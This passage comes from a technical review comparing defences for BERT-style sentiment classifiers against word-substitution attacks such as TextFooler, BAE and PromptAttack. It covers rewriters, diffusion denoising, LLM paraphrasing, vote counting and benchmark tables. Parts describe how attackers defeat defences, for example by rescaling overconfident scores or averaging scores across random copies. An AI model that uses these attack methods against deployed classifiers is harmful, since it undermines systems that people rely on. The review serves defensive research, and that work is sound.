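| DeepWordBug | 18.6 | 25.3 | 54.8 | 8 | 44 |
| BAE | 33.9 | 34.2 | 42.7 | 0 | 13 |

The standard rewriter recovers a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack it was trained on, and less of the accuracy lost to other attacks. A larger rewriter recovers considerably more, especially against misspellings, even though the training examples contained only word swaps. The result against BAE is weak partly because people often disagree with the original labels of the texts this attack produces.

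One rewriter can protect several classifiers. The version of ATINTER trained on attacks against BERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 5.0% to 25.1%. On MR, a rewriter trained on SST-2 did better than one trained on MR (29.3% compared with 21.1%), which Gupta and colleagues attribute to SST-2's larger number of training examples. Rewriting makes classification slower, however. ATINTER and the classifier together took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a classifier retrained with a defence called SHIELD.

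### Removing noise from the internal representation

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, leave the words unchanged and clean the vectors that BERT computes from them. They use a diffusion model, which learns to predict the random noise in its input so that it can subtract it. In training, they take the vectors $h$ from BERT's last layer for an unaltered text and mix in noise $\epsilon$:

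$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ starts just below 1 and shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so later steps contain more noise. A small extra layer learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $h_t$ and $t$. For a new review, the system makes ten slightly noisy copies of the vectors, subtracts the predicted noise in five steps, averages the copies and passes the result to the classifier.

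The extra layer never trains on altered reviews, so the method assumes that an attacker's swaps shift the vectors in a way the layer treats like random noise. Because BERT runs only once, labelling a text takes 267 billion arithmetic operations, fewer than the 459 billion for RanMASK with ten copies but more than the 46 billion for plain BERT.

The version in the next table adds this step to a BERT model trained with FreeLB++, which makes adversarial changes to word vectors during training without limiting the size of the changes. All figures are percentages for IMDB.

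| Attack | BERT | FreeLB++ alone | With DiffuseDef | Share recovered, FreeLB++ | Share recovered, DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 94.3 | 94.4 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 7.7 | 44.2 | 82.1 | 43 | 87 |
| TextBugger | 8.3 | 39.6 | 83.0 | 37 | 88 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.5 | 40.6 | 84.0 | 36 | 89 |
| T-PGD, white-box | 3.0 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 14 | 52 |
| SemAttack, white-box | 1.3 | 3.4 | 28.2 | 2 | 29 |

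In the same test, ATINTER reached 25.0% under TextFooler, a recovered share of 20%, the same as on SST-2.

DiffuseDef does far worse against the two white-box attacks than against the other three. Those three rely on small changes in the score, which the random noise blurs. Li, Zhou and colleagues say this is why TextFooler needed 3,174 queries per review instead of 540. The white-box attacks use gradients, so their results are probably closer to the share of reviews that can withstand a well-informed attacker.

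Even those results may be too high. In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (June 2026) report that no published adaptive attack has broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, a later mask-and-refill method, but that nobody has yet tried the obvious one, which computes gradients through every denoising step. An attack of this kind cut the accuracy of similar image defences by about 20 points on a standard set of small images.

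### Paraphrasing with large language models

A general-purpose language model can rewrite a review from a prompt alone, without special training. Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered. When the attacker had 50 candidate replacements per word, rewriting raised BERT's accuracy from 2.8% to 73.5%. With 12 candidates, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 79.3%. Rewriting would therefore have recovered 77% and 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack, respectively.

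But the prompt gives GPT-3.5 the correct label, which a defender wouldn't need a classifier to find if they already knew it. The prompt casts GPT-3.5 as a teacher marking a quiz, also supplies the altered text and the classifier's wrong label, and asks for a new sentence that the classifier will label correctly. GPT-3.5 could also satisfy this prompt by writing any clearly positive or negative sentence on the same subject.

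When Moraffah and colleagues asked the language model only for a paraphrase, accuracy on news stories was 52.7%, compared with 81.3% for the full prompt. The paraphrase recovered about 46% of the accuracy lost to the attack, compared with 85% for the full prompt. The comparison didn't cover film reviews. The accuracy figures before rewriting come from Li, Song and Qiu's paper, so they were probably measured on a different set of texts.

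Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, don't reveal the label. GPT-4o produces three new versions of each sentence, and BERT's labels for the three decide by majority vote:

- a paraphrase in plainer language;
- a summary;
- a back-translation, for which GPT-4o translates the sentence into another language and back into English.

To avoid sending texts to an outside company, they also trained three small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences. The table gives the SST-2 results for BERT in per cent.

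| Attack | No defence | GPT-4o rewrites | GPT-2 rewrites | Share recovered, GPT-4o | Share recovered, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 92.1 | 88.8 | – | – |
| TextFooler | 4.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 85 | 80 |
| PWWS | 12.3 | 82.0 | 76.5 | 88 | 81 |
| TextBugger | 27.4 | 88.8 | 80.1 | 96 | 82 |
| DeepWordBug | 15.5 | 89.5 | 85.9 | 97 | 92 |

These are among the highest recovered shares on SST-2, but they come from a fixed attack set made against BERT alone. The rewrites recover clearly more than a new random seed, which recovered 46% on such a set in Si and colleagues' test. It is unknown how much of this recovery would remain if an attacker searched through GPT-4o and BERT together, although such a search would be slow and expensive.

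Jiang and colleagues list 24.2% for ATINTER under TextFooler, almost the same as the 24.0% that Gupta and colleagues report. This is odd, because ATINTER should do better on adversarial texts that weren't designed to fool it. If Jiang and colleagues attacked ATINTER directly but not their own system, the comparison is unfair.

Neither study tests the simpler alternative of asking the language model for the label. GPT-4o did this well on the reviews that Guo and colleagues had altered to mislead BERT. A model that can restate the opinion in an altered review can presumably also classify it. Rewriting makes more sense when the operator has to keep an existing classifier, for instance because its labels are specific to the company.

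### Rewriting with a written explanation

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, to inspect a text's characters, words, structure and meaning in turn. The model then decides whether someone has tampered with the text, and returns a cleaned version with a short explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo then classifies the cleaned text.

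The test used PromptAttack, in which a prompt makes a language model write the altered text. On SST-2, the attack success rate fell from 56.0% to 40.9%. For a stronger version of the attack, whose prompt includes worked examples, it fell from 75.2% to 48.6%. On IMDB, the rate fell from 38.7% to 30.1%. The defence thus recovered 27%, 35% and 22% of the lost accuracy, respectively. The IMDB percentages fit a sample of 93 reviews, with 36 successful attacks before the defence and 28 after, so the gain there may come from eight reviews.

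These gains are modest, given that the attack set was fixed and the rewriter was strong. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that LLAMOS, an earlier rewriting system, reports better protection on SST-2. The target model, GPT-3.5-turbo, also dates from 2023. A current model may make fewer of these mistakes, which would leave less for a rewriter to repair.

Guan and colleagues present the explanations as their main contribution. Two annotators rated 40 examples, and in 72.5% of cases at least one of them would have trusted the defence on similar texts. Without step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 42.5%. However, all 40 examples were successful defences, and the annotators might have trusted a fluent explanation of a wrong correction just as much.

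### When "hate" becomes "love"

One published success involves a review of a film about child abuse. The reviewer calls the film sad and touching but complains that an unbelievable ending "kind of ruined it". The altered version ends with "But, except for that, I hate the movie." DeepSeek-Reasoner changed "hate" to "love", with the explanation that "hate" contradicted the positive tone of the rest.

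The change in this example was almost certainly a repair, because "except for that" after a complaint leads the reader to expect praise, and the example counts as a success only if the original review was positive. But the altered text is a poor adversarial example, since many people would take "I hate the movie" literally.

Whether the same edit is right in another case depends on how "hate" got into the review.

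| Origin of "hate" | The reviewer's opinion | Effect of changing it to "love" |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker put it in place of "love" | favourable | repairs the review |
| The reviewer wrote it by mistake | favourable | repairs the review |
| The reviewer meant it | unfavourable | falsifies the opinion |
| An attacker put it in place of "dislike" | unfavourable | falsifies the opinion |

All four histories can produce the same text, and the rewriter receives only the text, so it will make the same edit in all four cases, apart from random variation. A better language model can estimate more accurately how unusual the sentence is, but the sentence contains no record of who wrote which word.

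A rewriter can at best estimate the odds that a review was altered, which depend on how common attacks are, as they do for flagged reviews. Suppose a closing verdict that contradicts the rest of the review is ten times as common among altered reviews as among sincere ones. If half of all reviews are altered, as in a typical experiment, the odds are 10 to 1 that an attacker was at work. If only 1% are altered, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the reviewer meant it. The model can't infer from the text how common attacks are, and ExplainableGuard prompts it to look for tampering, which may make it overestimate the chance of an attack.

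Information from outside the text could settle some cases. A one-star rating next to "I hate the movie" suggests that the reviewer meant it, while a series of nearly identical submissions from one account suggests an attack.

A second published example shows the same risk. DeepSeek-Reasoner deleted the word "unfortunately", which an attacker had added to the end of a sentence praising the director Sam Mendes. The deletion was correct in this case, but a sincere critic can also reverse a compliment with the last word, as often happens in irony. Jiang and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to paraphrase the text and remove distinctive style and rhetorical embellishment, which may be the only sign that a reviewer doesn't mean the praise literally.

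An attacker could exploit the language model's tendency to smooth out contradictions. Most readers would consider a long, friendly review negative if it ended in a sincere "I hate the movie", but the model might rewrite it as praise, so the attacker would not need to fool the classifier.

### Counting the opinions that rewriting changes

A fair test of a rewriter therefore has to include reviews that nobody has altered, and count how often rewriting flips a correct label. For a group of reviews $G$ with true labels $y$, this flip rate is

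$$\frac{\#\{x \in G : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(R(x)) \ne y\}}{\#\{x \in G : f(x) = y\}}.$$

The groups of reviews should include clearly negative ones and mixed ones, such as a complaint after a page of praise. An average over ordinary test reviews can hide the problem, because most reviews in IMDB and SST-2 express a fairly clear opinion. People should also label the rewritten texts without seeing the originals. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the rewriter changed the opinion or the classifier misread a faithful paraphrase.

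The published evaluations fall short of this. Guan and colleagues report no results on unaltered reviews. Moraffah and colleagues list the classifier's accuracy without an attack, but they seem to have measured it before any rewriting. Gupta and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report clean accuracy after rewriting, but this shows only the net change. If rewriting makes ten correct labels wrong and eleven wrong labels correct, accuracy rises by the same amount as if it had corrected a single label and changed no others.

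The test samples are also too small. Jiang and colleagues' SST-2 percentages all fit a sample of 277 sentences, so their rise in clean accuracy from 91.7% to 92.1% amounts to one sentence. Their defence added 74 points to accuracy under TextFooler, but if an attacker has altered 1% of reviews, a net loss of 0.75 points on the other 99% would cancel that gain. Even if none of 277 correct labels had flipped, the true flip rate could still be about 1.1%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.75% would require about 400 correctly labelled reviews in each group with no flips.

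## The defences compared under the same attacks

The recovered shares in the previous sections come from tests with very different attackers. Even without a defence, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler ranges from about 2% to 28% in those papers. Li and colleagues removed many of these differences by training BERT with eleven defences and running the same attacks on each resulting model. Their benchmark dates from 2021, so it tests BERT-era models.

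### Rules for the attacker and the defender

The attacker has to stay within four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attacker may change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in an AG News story.
- The attacker may send at most 50 queries per word of the text.

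Li and colleagues chose 50 substitutes because adding more barely lowered accuracy any further. Their IMDB reviews average 208 words and their news stories 44, so the attacker can change about 21 words in a review and 13 in a story. The query limit probably matters little, since the highest average on IMDB was 2,372 queries, or about 11 per word, for TextBugger against SAFER.

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack each attacked every defended model on 1,000 random test texts per dataset. Defences that need a synonym list had to build it from ordinary GloVe vectors, while the attacker used vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. Defences that classify several randomly altered copies of a text had to average the raw scores instead of counting votes.

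### Results on film reviews

The table shows BERT's accuracy on IMDB in per cent. The last column gives the lowest and highest recovered share across the three attacks.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | – |
| Augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 2–12 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2–11 |
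| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 6–11 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 14–35 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 16–19 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 | 22–25 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 18–23 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 36–40 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 | 40–43 |

FreeLB++, which trains on perturbed word vectors without limiting the perturbation's length, performs best. It recovers about two fifths of the lost accuracy and raises clean accuracy by a point. Its lead over SAFER is 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. With 1,000 reviews, only the TextFooler lead is clearly larger than sampling error, although Li and colleagues say that FreeLB++ beats all earlier defences by a large margin under every attack.

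The ranking is different for news stories. On AG News, augmentation kept 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler, ahead of SAFER (31.8%) and FreeLB (31.6%). Results on news topics are therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence for a sentiment classifier. Unfortunately, Li and colleagues ran both of their follow-up experiments on AG News.

The benchmark compares some preprocessing with training, since SAFER and RanMASK change the text before classification. But it includes no spelling corrector, synonym encoder, detector or rewriter.

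### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

ASCC does far worse here than in its own paper, where it recovered about 70% of the accuracy that BERT lost to the genetic attack. One likely reason is that it no longer has the attacker's synonym lists. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues gave three defences those lists. The table shows accuracy (%) under TextFooler on AG News. Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under this attack and 94.5% on clean text.

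| Defence | Separate synonym lists | Attacker's lists | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 12 → 26 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 13 → 34 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 17 → 36 |

Sharing the synonym lists roughly doubled or nearly tripled the recovered share, but none of the three defences reached the 51.5% of FreeLB++, which uses no synonym list.

The "separate" lists also overlap a good deal. About 70% of the words in the defender's lists appear in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's lists contain 73% of the defender's synonyms. Li and colleagues don't report the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender also has, which would be more useful because a defence fails on swaps that its lists don't include. If the attacker's synonyms came from a completely different source, the three defences might do worse than the middle column suggests.

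### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

The second experiment changed only how SAFER and RanMASK combine the results for their random copies. The figures are again percentages for AG News under TextFooler.

| Defence | Averaged scores | Counted votes | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 | 17 → 79 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 | 3 → 66 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 | 25 → 38 |

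Counting votes made SAFER appear to be a near-complete defence, although the classifier and the random changes were the same as before. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to vote counts hiding useful score changes from the attacker. If all 100 copies of a story get the same label, the attacker sees a score of 100%. A harmful swap may make the classifier less certain about every copy, but the score stays at 100% unless a vote changes. TextFooler skips a word when no substitute lowers the score, so it misses swaps that would have worked in combination.

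The results for the two versions of RanMASK fit this explanation. With only 5% of the words hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to vote the same way, which hides the most information from the attacker. Voting added 47 points for this version. With 90% hidden, the copies disagree more often, so the vote shares still change a little with each swap, and voting added only 10 points. If voting mainly corrected mistakes, the version with more varied copies should have gained more.

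Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, provide direct evidence that hiding the scores is enough to produce such gains. They divided the raw scores of a sentiment classifier trained on MR (a version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT) by a very small number before turning them into probabilities. This leaves every predicted label unchanged but pushes its probability close to 1.

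Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", and a swap lowers the 4 to 2. Normally, the probability of "negative" falls from 98% to 88%, so the attacker knows the swap was useful. If the scores are first divided by 0.1, the 4 and the 2 become 40 and 20, and both give probabilities so close to 100% that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to the same number.

| Attack | Original classifier | Made overconfident | After the attacker's correction |
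|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent, and clean accuracy was 89.0% throughout. Under TextFooler, the overconfident model appears to recover 51% of the lost accuracy, more than any defence in the IMDB table, although it resists no additional rewordings. For the last column, the attacker used some labelled reviews to rescale the scores to sensible levels, used the rescaled scores to search for harmful word swaps, and submitted the resulting texts to the unchanged overconfident model.

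Some training methods accidentally make a model overconfident. When Raina and colleagues added gradient normalisation to PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.9% to 58.0%, but it fell to 17.7% when the attacker corrected for the overconfidence.

Rescaling doesn't work on vote counts, because a count of 100 to 0 contains nothing to rescale. But an attacker with a copy of SAFER could average the scores over the random copies of the text, use that average to search for an adversarial text, and then submit the result to the voting system. The averaged score and the vote usually give the same label, so this attack would probably lower accuracy towards the 31.8% in the first column.

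### Why later papers report higher figures

In 2025, Bouri and Saoud tabulated the IMDB results of twelve BERT defences under TextFooler. Accuracy under attack is 45.3% for FreeLB++, 84.4% for Text-CRS, which votes over random copies, and 90.6% for their own Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), which penalises sensitivity to changes in the input. The table seems to combine three separate tests, so the apparent doubling of accuracy in four years may not be reliable.

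Most of the older rows match the benchmark of Li and colleagues, apart from rounding. SAFER is an exception, with 93.5% on clean text and 9.5% under attack, compared with 91.5% and 39.5% in the benchmark. The 9.5% is probably a copying error, since it looks like 39.5% with a digit missing.

| | Benchmark of Li and colleagues | Text-CRS | GBM with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews counted | 1,000 random test reviews | 500 altered reviews that had fooled undefended BERT | 500 test reviews |
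| Model that the attacker searched | each defended model | undefended BERT | not stated |
| Defender's synonyms | ordinary GloVe neighbours | ordinary GloVe neighbours | no list needed |
| Share of words changed | at most 10% | no limit stated | TextFooler's default settings |
| Queries | at most 50 per word | no limit stated | TextFooler's default settings |

The Text-CRS figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack set, which contains only reviews that undefended BERT classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Undefended BERT therefore scores 0% on this set by construction. SAFER scored almost the same as Text-CRS on it, but scored only 39.5% when TextFooler attacked it directly. Text-CRS might therefore also score about 40% under the benchmark's rules, although nobody seems to have tested this.

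Looser limits on the attacker should make the attack stronger, so they can't explain why the later figures are higher. They may also have little effect on an undefended model. Jin and colleagues fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of IMDB reviews while changing 5.1% of the words on average, well below the benchmark's limit of 10%. The limit probably protects a well-defended model more, because the attacker has to change more words to fool it.

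Tests of the mask-and-refill defence showed that the number of substitutes per word can greatly affect the results, so two papers can use an attack with the same name and start from very different baselines.

Bouri and Saoud do not explain GBM's 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler. GBM's clean accuracy is 92.1%, so if both figures cover all 500 reviews, TextFooler changed the label of only seven or eight of the roughly 460 that GBM first labelled correctly. They say they used 500 reviews for a fair comparison with Text-CRS. If they also used ready-made altered reviews, their result comes from a fixed attack set as well. If they counted only reviews that the model first labelled correctly, as *S-GBT* does, the accuracy over all reviews would be about 83%.

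### Newer comparisons

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, extended the benchmark to more tasks and newer defences, all of which act during training. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) adds DNE and SAFER. Both papers report results for TextFooler, with its default settings, against BERT on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with the recovered share in brackets.

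| Defence | Wang and Lin | *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| PGD | 8.7 (3) | 12.6 (7) |
| FreeLB | 8.6 (2) | 10.8 (5) |
| Flooding-X | 11.6 (6) | 4.1 (−3) |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 (11) | 18.1 (14) |
| DNE | – | 10.9 (5) |
| SAFER | – | 7.6 (1) |
| PURE | – | 30.4 (28) |
| High-temperature training (TTSO++) | 43.3 (43) | – |

Nearly all the older defences recover much less here than on IMDB. FreeLB's weak result is especially striking. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03 from a starting perturbation of 0.05, so the perturbation could only reach a length of about 0.2 and their limit of 1 never applied. Their version of FreeLB is therefore much like FreeLB++ with fewer steps. The short sentences and the lack of a limit on the number of changed words may both contribute to the weak result.

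The two columns also show how much results can vary between training runs. The model, the test sentences and the attack settings are the same, yet Flooding-X differs by 7.5 points and PGD by almost 4. Sampling error can't explain this, since both tests used the full test set. So a gap of a few points between two defences is weak evidence that one is better, even within one benchmark.

PURE, the new method in the second paper, removes the direction along which each text's vectors vary most. It needs no adversarial examples and lowered clean accuracy by only about a point. It helped Qwen2.5, a newer language model, much less, raising its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five directions raised that accuracy to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 6 points.

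The highest figure in the table needs the most caution. High-temperature training divides the raw scores by about 10 during training, so the model learns to produce larger scores to compensate. In normal use the scores are not divided, and the model can become extremely confident, which is what misled TextFooler in the experiments above. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the original version of the method, corrected for this by rescaling the scores before the attack. With this correction, the method raised DeBERTa's accuracy on MR under attack from 18.8% to 26.8%, a recovered share of 12%. Wang and Lin mention no such correction, and their figures for the original method with DeBERTa on MR give a share of 47%. The two tests used different temperatures, but much of the larger gain may come from misleading the attack rather than from making the model more robust.

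The nearest comparison for preprocessing in a stricter sense is another experiment by Bouri and Saoud, which tests the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) against several training defences on IMDB. When PWWS attacked a CNN, accuracy was 62.2% with SEM and 74.0% with ASCC. On clean reviews, SEM was ahead, 87.6% to 84.8%. Results for a BiLSTM were similar. On these figures, SEM labels more reviews correctly than ASCC unless an attacker has altered more than about a fifth of them. The 2026 paper on *S-GBT* repeats these results, so it is not an independent test.

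No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to test spelling correction, word repair or rewriting alongside adversarial training for sentiment analysis. No adaptive attack from those years seems to target any of these preprocessing steps either. Even the newer benchmarks rely on attacks from 2018 to 2020, partly because the standard attack software includes few later ones.

Two studies of detectors for AI-written text come closer to comparing the defences under the same attacks, though their results may not carry over to sentiment analysis. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), A2T's attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against an undefended detector. The success rate fell to 29.1% with virtual adversarial training, 14.3% with Text-CRS, 11.2% with RanMASK and 5.1% with the paper's own form of adversarial training.

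*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tested eight versions of a detector, with cleaning applied to the training texts, the incoming texts, both or neither. Cleaning replaces look-alike characters and removes invisible ones. Under attack, six versions lost less than 3.4 points. The other two, which had trained on cleaned text but received uncleaned text in the test, lost 12.8 and 15.8 points. Cleaning had turned many altered training texts back into exact copies of their originals, and the developers deleted these copies as duplicates, so these two versions never learned to handle the alterations.
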